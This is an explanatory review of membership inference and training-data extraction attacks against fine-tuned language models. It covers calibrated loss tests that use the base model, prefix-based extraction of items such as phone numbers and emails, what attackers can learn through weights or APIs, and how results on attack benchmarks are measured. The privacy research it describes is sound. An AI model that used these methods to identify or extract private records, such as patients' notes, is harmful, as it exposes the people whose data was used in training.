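# Membership inference and data extraction against fine-tuned language models

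## What fine-tuning is, and what the two attacks try to learn

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI train these models on very large collections of mostly public text. Other organisations then continue the training on their own records, such as a hospital's clinical notes, a bank's emails or a software firm's source code. This second round of training is called fine-tuning. It makes the model better at the organisation's work and also leaves traces of the private records in the model.

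Attackers exploit those traces in two ways. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set. Extraction means making the model generate training content that the attacker did not supply, such as a patient's diagnosis or a password in a code file.

### Loss, epochs and fine-tuning

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

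$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a clinical note reads "chest pain since Tuesday". If the model gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.05, the loss on that token is 3.0, and if it gave 0.6, the loss is 0.5. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of that average. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to lower the loss on the training texts, and nearly every attack on training data relies on this reduction.

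The first round of training is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is a typical example. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text for about 12 epochs, or passes over the whole training set. Its loss on the training text ended up only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. This difference is called the generalization gap.

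Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and runs the same training procedure on a far smaller dataset, which the model memorizes more easily. Developers usually hold back some records, measure the loss on them during training, and keep the saved copy with the lowest loss, called the best-validation checkpoint. The target model is the fine-tuned model under attack.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each adapted copy of a model with 175 billion parameters is another 175 billion parameters to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the layer then uses

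$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The rank $r$ is small, and $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the base model. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix side and 8 as a typical rank. Full fine-tuning of a square matrix of that size trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues used an even lower rank on GPT-3 and adapted only some of its matrices, which cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

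The small number of parameters in this addition does not by itself show that it cannot hold anyone's records. At 16 bits each, 65,536 numbers take up as much disk space as about 20,000 words of plain English, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices. This is not an estimate of leakage, because training does not pack text into weights anywhere near that tightly.

### Membership inference as a game

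The usual definition of membership inference is a game between the model's owner and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the game as follows.

1. The owner draws a training set from some source of records and trains a model on it.
2. The owner flips a coin. On one side, the owner picks a record from the training set (a member). On the other, the owner draws a fresh record from the same source (a non-member).
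3. The owner hands the record to the attacker, who may query the model.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

Random guessing wins half the time, and *SoK* (2022), which catalogues such games, counts any advantage over that baseline as leakage. For a fine-tuned model, the training set in question is the private fine-tuning data, not the base model's pretraining data.

Step 2 requires members and non-members to come from the same source, but researchers have often broken that rule. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on pretrained models that took members from before the model's cut-off date and non-members from after it. A classifier with no access to the model could do well on those tests because old text differs from new text. On fairly split data, the same attacks did little better than chance against pretrained models.

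The simplest membership inference attack computes the model's loss on the record and answers "member" if the loss falls below some threshold. But a predictable sentence has a low loss under any decent model, even one that never trained on it. Attackers therefore often correct the score using the loss of a reference model, a second model that shows how predictable the text is without the private data. This correction is called calibration, and the public base model is an obvious choice of reference model.

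An attacker who plays this game already has the record and learns which collection it belongs to. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that someone holding a person's genome could tell whether it was in a database that had published only summary statistics. If everyone in the database has the same disease, membership reveals that the person has it. Similarly, if an HIV clinic fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence, an employer or insurer who can place a harmless letter about a changed appointment in that set learns the patient's condition. Membership in a set of restaurant reviews reveals much less about a person.

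### Two ways to extract text

In a prefix attack, the attacker gives the model the text that preceded a secret and lets it continue. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes the usual test, which splits a training record into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and counts the record as extracted if the model continues with exactly the suffix. Most researchers use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so a single attempt determines whether the record counts as extracted.

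A real attacker seldom has the true prefix. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists the alternatives: an empty prompt, text from the same field, or a plausible opening such as "John Doe suffers from". Researchers who hold the training data can test every record with its true prefix. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that Nasr and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what an outsider could extract. This is an assumption, because an outsider might find a prompt that works better than the true prefix.

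The other method needs no target. The attacker generates many texts, ranks them by how much more probable they are under the target model than under a reference model, and inspects the top of the list. The ranking step is a membership test applied to the model's own output. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with three ways of generating texts and six ways of ranking them. They took 100 candidates from each combination, 1,800 in all, and over 600 were word-for-word training text. In the best combination, the share was 67%. One text contained a person's name, address, email, phone and fax numbers, all of which are personally identifiable information (PII).

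Word-for-word reproduction alone does not prove extraction. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. A model fine-tuned on hospital notes will complete "alert and oriented to" with "person, place and time" for any patient. To count as extraction, *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to generate the training text with a higher probability than its behavior on comparable unseen text can explain.

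One extraction test on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training set (members) and 5,000 from entries that postdate it (non-members). Each prompt was 50 tokens long. The model got the next 10 tokens exactly right for 7.54% of members and 1.84% of non-members, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the longer test found fewer cases, but nearly all of them were real extraction.

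For a fine-tuned model, the natural comparison is with records from the same hospital or firm that were left out of the training set. Failing the criterion does not show that a record is absent from the weights, because another prompt might bring it out.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has downloaded the weights can compute the loss on any text, compute gradients (how the loss would change with each weight), generate unlimited text, and run the same measurements on the base model. vLLM, a free program for running models, can return the log probability of each token in a prompt, which gives the loss in one pass. Anyone who publishes a LoRA adapter grants this level of access. As Ran and colleagues point out, the adapter is useless without its base model, so its page normally names that model.

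With an API, a paid connection to a model on someone else's servers, what an attacker can do depends largely on which probabilities the API returns. Fireworks' *Create Completion* interface can return the prompt with its log probabilities, so an attacker can score a suspected record almost as well as with the weights, though without gradients. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* interface returns probabilities only for tokens the model generates, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. An attacker therefore can't submit a record and get its loss directly, but has to supply the opening, check whether the true next token is among the 20, and repeat for later tokens. This is slow and gives no probability for tokens outside the 20. Ran and colleagues set aside this middle level of access because they say current APIs don't return what such attacks need, which is roughly true of OpenAI's interface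 but not of Fireworks'.

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* notice, existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, but they can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

With text output only, as in an ordinary chatbot, the attacker can only ask repeatedly and count the results. If a secret has probability $p$ of appearing in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a secret that appears once in a thousand attempts on average, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. Much of what a model has memorized is far too unlikely to appear for this method to work. Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by their criterion, but only 12.3% of the book would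 come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

The usual labels for these levels are unreliable, because two results under the same label may involve quite different attackers. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who sees token probabilities as "black-box", while Ran and colleagues use "gray-box" for much the same thing. Wu and Cao use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows part of the training data and "white-box" for one who has all of it.

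### How to measure a membership test

A membership test gives each record a score. The most common measure of its quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The AUC averages over all records and thresholds, so it doesn't show whether an attack can identify some people with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on each person. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first endangers anyone. The problem also occurs in practice. On an image classifier, the simple loss test was right 60% of the time, but its success came from recognising non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss,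 where the test should have been most reliable at identifying members, only 48% were members.

They therefore recommend reporting how many members a test finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of members detected when at most 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged. Carlini and colleagues would use a lower false-positive rate, 0.1% or even 0.001%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) adds that such measures fit European data protection law, under which the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single out a person.

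Even a good figure can mislead if members are rare. Take 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 are members, and a test with 50% TPR at 1% FPR. It flags 50 of the 100 members. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 non-members, which is 99 records. Of the 149 flagged records, two thirds are false alarms. The same test on other mixtures gives:

| Members among 10,000 candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
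|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The coin-flip game corresponds to the first row. An attacker who checks a city's residents to find one clinic's patients is closer to the last. In the middle row, a flag still raises the probability that a record was in the fine-tuning data from one in a hundred to one in three, which may be enough for an attacker who has other evidence about the person.

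### Canaries and differential privacy

A canary is a secret that a researcher makes up or chooses and plants in the training data to measure leakage, such as a sentence with a random nine-digit number. The researcher knows exactly what the secret is and how often it occurs, so its membership is certain. Canaries cannot test a model that already exists, because someone has to add them to the data before training starts.

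Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one training record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value gives a stricter guarantee. The common way to get this guarantee is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to limit how far that example can move the weights in one step, and adds random noise. Carlini and colleagues note that DP-SGD takes longer than ordinary training and usually reduces accuracy.

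Under this guarantee, no membership test can have a true-positive rate above $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most about 2.7% of members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate, although real attacks may detect far fewer members than it allows. The guarantee applies to one record at a time, so it is much weaker for a patient with forty notes in the training set than for a patient with one.

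## Theory: why small, repeated training sets are memorized

Fine-tuned models leak more than pretrained ones mainly because their training sets are small and repeated several times during training. This section explains why that matters, starting with the effect of one training step on one token.

### One training step

Before it outputs probabilities, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

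$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the correct next token is $c$, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_c=-z_c+\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit of token $v$, the second term gives $p_v$. The first gives −1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=c]$$

This gradient is the predicted distribution minus the one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p_c$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability.

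After "since" in the earlier note, "chest pain since Tuesday", a model might assign probabilities of 0.05 to "Tuesday", 0.60 to "Monday" and 0.35 to "yesterday". A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits changes them by +0.95, −0.60 and −0.35, which raises the probability of "Tuesday" from 5% to 18%. If the model had already given "Tuesday" 95%, a step of the same size would have added less than half a percentage point.

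Real training changes weights that all predictions share, so a step on one note also shifts the predictions for others. An unseen note about chest pain becomes more probable too, but no step trains directly on its tokens. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tested this on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members by counting how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the correct token had risen 69% of the time in members and 52% in non-members at positions where the model's top guess was wrong, compared with 32% and 28% where it was right. Two larger models, fine-tuned on news and on code, showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

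The test is slightly biased towards the theory. Where the fine-tuned model's top guess is right, the token can only have risen in rank if the base model's top guess was wrong, which leaves less room for a difference. Still, the gradient argument predicts the gap at wrongly predicted tokens, and Ilić and colleagues built a membership attack on that gap.

### Each record's share of the updates

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 notes of equal length for 3 epochs, with 16 notes in each step. The run takes 1,875 steps and processes 30,000 notes, counting repeats. Each note accounts for 3 of those 30,000, or one ten-thousandth of the training signal. More epochs would not change that share, but each note would contribute directly to more updates.

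For comparison, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A 500-token document that appears once in that corpus makes up one part in 30 billion of it. The hospital note's share is 3 million times as large.

This is only a rough guide to memorization, because it ignores the size of the steps and whether other records reinforce or undo a push, but it has experimental support. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained matching models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from zero to 256. For the same number of copies, models memorized a text better when the corpus was smaller. Models could also forget text that appeared only early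 in training. Fine-tuning allows less time for forgetting, because every record is repeated each epoch and the run ends soon after its last appearance.

### Shared patterns first, peculiar details later

If half of the 10,000 notes contain "alert and oriented to person, place and time", one epoch pushes the model towards that phrase 5,000 times. A phone number in only one note gets one push per epoch, and the other patients' numbers push towards different digits. The model therefore learns the phrase early. Once it predicts the phrase well, $1-p_c$ is close to zero and the phrase contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Most of the remaining gradient comes from details that the notes don't share.

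*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this two-stage account of fine-tuning and tests it with synthetic job applications. The model had to produce each applicant's "portal number", which followed from six details in the file by an unstated rule. The researchers kept the files the same and made the rule harder in five steps. The model learned the easiest rule within a few epochs and had memorized almost nothing at the best-validation checkpoint. It never learned the harder rules and instead tied each number to the applicant's name and ID.

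The two stages can overlap. When a model was trained on student essays containing real names and email addresses, its memorization of those details rose from the start of training, while it was still getting better at predicting the rest of the essay. "First" and "later" describe when a model learns individual patterns, so there may be no point in a run when it has learned all the general patterns without memorizing any private data.

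### Memorization and the generalization gap

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also connect memorization to the generalization gap. Split a dataset at random into halves $A$ and $B$, and train one model on each with the same recipe. Write $\ell_A(x)$ and $\ell_B(x)$ for the two models' losses on a record $x$. For a random record from half $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_B(x)-\ell_A(x)]=\mathbb{E}[\ell_A(\text{unseen record})]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_A(\text{training record})]$$

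The left side is model $A$'s expected advantage in log probability on its own training record, and the right side is its expected generalization gap. The two are equal because model $B$ was not trained on $x$ and both models come from the same procedure and the same kind of data, so $\ell_B(x)$ is on average the same as model $A$'s loss on unseen records. If model $A$'s loss per token averages 2.5 on unseen notes and 2.1 on its own, its expected advantage over model $B$ is 0.4 per token. A typical training token is then about 1.5 times as probable under model $A$ as under model $B$.

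The identity assumes that records are independent draws from one source and that the average covers every token in the training loss. If one patient's notes fall in both halves, model $B$ may have memorized the patient's name too, and the comparison will not detect the memorization. An attacker who uses the public base model as the reference model makes a different comparison, because the fine-tuned model also outperforms the base model on hospital notes it has not seen.

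An older result turns the gap into an attack. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose the loss can never exceed some bound $B$. Their attacker computes the loss $\ell$ on a record and answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$. The advantage is then

$$\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\text{member}]}{B}\right)-\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\text{non-member}]}{B}\right)=\frac{\text{generalization gap}}{B}$$

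A token's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a language model's loss has no upper bound and the attacker has to cap it. With a cap of 10 and a gap of 0.4 in the capped loss, the attacker's advantage is 0.04, which means guessing right 52% of the time. Calibrated attacks can do much better than this crude one, so the formula gives a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve.

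A small gap does not show that a model is safe. Yeom and colleagues prove this with a malicious training program that hides membership information in the model's answers to secret queries while barely changing the gap. The gap is also an average, like the AUC, so a model that gains 3 per token on 100 of its 10,000 notes and nothing on the rest has a gap of only 0.03, even though those 100 patients are badly exposed.

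Later work supports the general link between overfitting and leakage. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack Carlini and colleagues proposed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compares the target model's loss on a record with the losses of many reference models trained with and without that record. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that most of LiRA's apparent advantage disappears against models trained with measures against overfitting or with transfer learning (starting from an already trained model). Fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning, so starting from a public model does not make leakage inevitable.

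### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured how much information a model can hold by training small GPT-style models from scratch on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Because random strings have no pattern to learn, the number of bits a model has memorized is the total information in the dataset minus the bits still needed to encode it with the model's help. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

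At that rate, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, could store about 446 million bits. A set of 10,000 notes of 500 tokens each, with an unseen-text loss of 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token, contains about 18 million bits of unpredictable content, so the model has about 25 times the capacity needed to store it. By the same calculation, 15 trillion tokens contain nearly 1,900 times as much unpredictable content as a model with 8 billion parameters can store.

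The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8. Even at that rate, GPT-2 could hold the notes about five times over. A bigger uncertainty is that these experiments trained models from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model has already used much of its capacity, and nobody has shown how much of that capacity fine-tuning can reuse. Capacity is also only an upper limit on memorization, and training may stop long before a model reaches it.

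With real text, Morris and colleagues found that a simple loss attack gets weaker as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity. They fitted a formula to small models and used it to predict the attack's F1 score on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of flagged records that are members with the share of members found, and guessing scores 0.5 in their tests. The formula predicted 0.95 for 18.9 million short sequences and 0.55 for 171 million, and they measured 0.96 and 0.55. The formula covers only this attack's performance on an average record, so some records may still be easy to identify in a huge corpus.

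### Why rare examples may have to be memorized

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for some data, no training method can avoid memorization without losing accuracy. He considers a classifier (a model that assigns labels) trained on data made up of many subgroups, most of them rare. Some subgroups appear in the training set only once. A few of these are common enough to appear again when the model is in use, and memorizing the label of the one example helps the model label those later cases correctly. Others will practically never recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the subgroups that will recur from those that won't, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize them all.

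Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model is much more likely to get it right when the example is in the training set than when it is not. Averaged over the training set, this difference in probability equals the expected generalization gap, much like the identity above. He also estimates how much error a classifier adds by not memorizing. His example has 50,000 items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples appear only once, and a classifier that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible one.

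The argument assumes, among other things, that the model cannot work out the rare label from the other data and that learning one example helps with others in the same subgroup. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites supporting experiments on images and language but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

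The argument applies to some details in private records but not to others. Memorizing a link between unusual symptoms and a rare disease from one patient's note may help a model with the next patient, but memorizing the first patient's phone number almost certainly won't. Feldman's theorem is about labels and does not imply that a useful clinical model must be able to reproduce phone numbers. It does suggest that a defence which limits all memorization equally will reduce accuracy most on rare cases.

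### The contrast with pretraining

If attacks succeed because datasets are small and repeated, they should do badly on pretraining data, and on fair tests they do. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, has an official train/test split. For models of up to 12 billion parameters, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub. They attribute the weak results to the huge dataset and the single pass over most of it, and they found that attacks on other models improved with more epochs.

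They also point out that many non-members contain text from the training set. In the Wikipedia test articles, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also occur somewhere in the training set. Overlap alone can't explain how well attacks work, though, because they worked best on GitHub, which had the highest overlap of the sources they list, at 76.9%.

Attacks had scored much better on unfairly split tests, like the date-based ones described earlier. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) identified this problem in eight published benchmarks, where simple classifiers that never queried the model beat the best reported attacks. On WikiMIA, which splits Wikipedia articles by date, a classifier that looked only at which words appeared found 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best real attack. Narrowing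 the date gap to one month did not fix the problem in a set of scientific papers, because a paper from March 2023 was about 25 times as likely as one from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a conference's submission file. Researchers who fine-tune their own model can avoid this problem by choosing at random which records to leave out.

That left open whether pretrained models leak little or the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried LiRA, which had required too much compute to run at this scale, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them in each main attack. The AUC was clearly above chance but never reached 0.7 against models trained for one epoch on the amount of data usually recommended for their size.

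Membership inference worked better when the training data was repeated. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the dataset. Training the model twice on half the data, which kept the total number of tokens the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. This doubled both the number of times each text was used to update the model and each text's share of the updates, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The gain was mostly in average performance, since the second epoch did not help the attack find more members at very low false-positive rates. Against a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten.

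One of their results doesn't fit the share-of-updates argument. After a single epoch on datasets of 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about 1 million texts and fell below 0.7 at both ends of the range. By the argument, it should have been highest for the smallest dataset, where each text has the largest share of the updates. It was probably low there because one pass over 50,000 texts barely trains a model that starts from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so it should not have this problem.

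Detecting that a text was in the training data is also different from recovering it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

But a near-chance average AUC does not prove that everyone in a pretraining corpus is safe, because the average can hide serious leaks. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) gave Pythia 6.9B the text just before an email address or phone number in each of 500 Pile documents. In 32 attempts per document, the model produced the exact address or number for 83 of them, and did not produce it when given an unrelated opening. Some of the 83 may be addresses that are guessable from the name before them or that appear in many documents, and the test with an unrelated opening does not rule out either.

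### What the theory leaves unexplained

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs that reached the same training loss and found that those with a higher learning rate, which takes larger steps, memorized more, both on clinical cases and on student essays. The gradient argument doesn't explain this difference. To a first approximation, many small steps and fewer large ones that reach the same loss have raised the probability of the training tokens equally, so they should lead to about the same amount of memorization. They suggest that a large step imprints more of each individual example, but say they don't know why a smaller rate memorizes less. The difference was smaller when they measured memorization against a model trained on the other half of the data.

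The theory also doesn't fully explain the effect of model size. The capacity argument suggests that bigger models should leak more, and Hayes and colleagues found this when they kept the dataset fixed. When they increased the data along with the model, the AUC no longer rose consistently with size. It was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in fine-tuned models at the best-validation checkpoint, and on the essays the order of the models changed with the learning rate.

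## Attack benchmarks: using the base model to calibrate a membership test

The plain loss test wrongly flags routine notes the model has never seen, and it misses unusual training notes whose loss is still high after training. Ilić and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 after three epochs of full fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Its AUC was 0.725, but at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) it found only 4.1% of members.

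That experiment follows the usual design of an attack benchmark. Researchers fine-tune a public model on part of a public dataset, hold back another part as non-members, and measure how well each attack separates the two. Many of the stronger attacks correct the loss with a reference model and differ mainly in which one they use.

### Deriving the calibrated score

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test that finds the most members at a given false-positive rate, provided the member and non-member hypotheses are both fully specified. The test divides the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other and compares the ratio to a threshold.

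Here the evidence is the target model's loss $\ell$ on a record $x$. Imagine repeating the fine-tuning many times, sometimes with $x$ in the training set and sometimes without it. The losses on $x$ would cluster around one average, $\mu_{\text{in}}(x)$, when the model had trained on it and around a higher one, $\mu_{\text{out}}(x)$, when it had not. If both clusters are normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, the log of the ratio is

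$$\log\frac{\Pr(\ell\mid\text{member})}{\Pr(\ell\mid\text{non-member})}=\frac{g}{\sigma^2}\left(\mu_{\text{out}}(x)-\ell-\frac{g}{2}\right),\qquad g=\mu_{\text{out}}(x)-\mu_{\text{in}}(x)$$

If $g$ and $\sigma$ are about the same for every record, only $\mu_{\text{out}}(x)-\ell$ varies, and the attacker can rank records by it. This is the loss expected without training on the record, minus the loss observed. The attacker doesn't know $\mu_{\text{out}}(x)$ but can use the base model's loss as a stand-in. For a text of $n$ tokens, that gives the calibrated score:

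$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\log p_{\text{target}}(x)-\log p_{\text{base}}(x)\right]$$

The table below works this out for two invented notes that begin with "Patient", counting each later word as one token.

| | "denies chest pain" (non-member) | "bitten by lemur" (member) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the base model | 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.036 | 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002 |
| Probability under the target model | 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.072 | 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.000004 |
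| Loss under the base model | 1.11 | 5.14 |
| Loss under the target model | 0.88 | 4.14 |
| Calibrated score | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The plain loss test incorrectly picks the routine note because that note has a much lower loss. But fine-tuning only doubled the routine note's probability, while it made the lemur note 20 times as probable, so the calibrated score correctly picks the lemur note.

The routine note's score is still above zero because the model learned the phrase from other patients' notes. This effect is large in practice. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 educational texts for 3 epochs. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on members and 0.331 on non-members, about 84% as much. Because fine-tuning also lowers the loss on non-members, the base model's loss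 is usually too high an estimate of $\mu_{\text{out}}(x)$.

### Fifteen attacks, with and without the base model

Mireshghallah and colleagues had already used a reference model to attack models trained on clinical notes. In LoRA-Leak, Ran and colleagues tested whether subtracting the base model's score also improves other attacks. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia 2.8B and Llama-2 7B. They trained each model separately on 10,000 news articles to classify (AG News), 10,000 chatbot conversations (OAsst) and 8,000 medical exam questions (MedQA).

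Ran and colleagues trained all nine models for 3 epochs at rank 4, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped at 3 epochs because the loss on held-out data was still fairly low at that point. They tested 512 random members and 512 random non-members of each dataset. Their attacker has the weights of both the target and the base model but knows nothing about the fine-tuning data or settings.

Eight of the fifteen attacks use only the target model. Six of those eight also have a calibrated version, which compares the attack's score under the target model with its score under the base model. The fifteenth is SPV-MIA, which brings its own reference model. These are the AUCs against Llama-2, with the calibrated result after the arrow:

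| Attack | What it measures | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Zlib | Loss compared with the text's compressed size | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.575 |
| Neighborhood | Loss compared with that of reworded copies | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |
| MoPe | Loss compared with the loss after adding noise to the weights | 0.635 → 0.731 | 0.508 → 0.561 | 0.560 → 0.640 |
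| Min-K% | Log probability of the least probable tokens | 0.664 → 0.731 | 0.550 → 0.595 | 0.635 → 0.674 |
| Min-K%++ | The same, adjusted for the spread of log probabilities over the vocabulary | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |
| GradNorm-θ | Size of the gradient on the LoRA weights | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.600 |
| GradNorm-x | Size of the gradient on the vectors that represent the input tokens | 0.650 → 0.679 | 0.567 → 0.588 | 0.624 → 0.613 |

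Zlib has no calibrated version because it already corrects for the text's difficulty. GradNorm-θ has none because the base model has no LoRA weights.

Across the three models and three datasets, calibration raised the AUC in 46 of 54 comparisons, by as much as 0.146. Six of the eight exceptions involved GradNorm-x, and the other two involved Min-K%++ on GPT-2. With only 512 member and 512 non-member texts, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, so many of the individual gains could be due to chance. The comparisons also share models and texts, so they are not independent, but the overall pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

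Ran and colleagues measured the attacks by AUC alone, while Ilić and colleagues also reported detection at a low false positive rate (FPR). For Llama-2 fine-tuned on news with LoRA, subtracting the base model's loss raised the AUC from 0.691 to 0.844, but the share of members found at a 1% FPR rose only from 1.6% to 3.8%.

The analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests why. The tokens whose loss fell most were mainly terms common throughout the dataset, and such large drops were about as frequent in non-members as in members. A non-member with many of these terms can therefore get one of the highest calibrated scores, and false positives with the highest scores do the most harm to the result at a low FPR. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues and Ilić and colleagues both use attacks that examine single tokens or short passages.

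### When calibration stops helping

Ran and colleagues also trained their models for 10 epochs and repeated the attacks after each one. The best AUC came close to 1 in some cases, especially for Llama-2. On the medical questions, the best calibrated attack continued to outperform the best uncalibrated one. On the chatbot conversations, it did better early on but worse as the models overfitted. Ran and colleagues attribute this reversal to the shrinking scale of the target model's scores.

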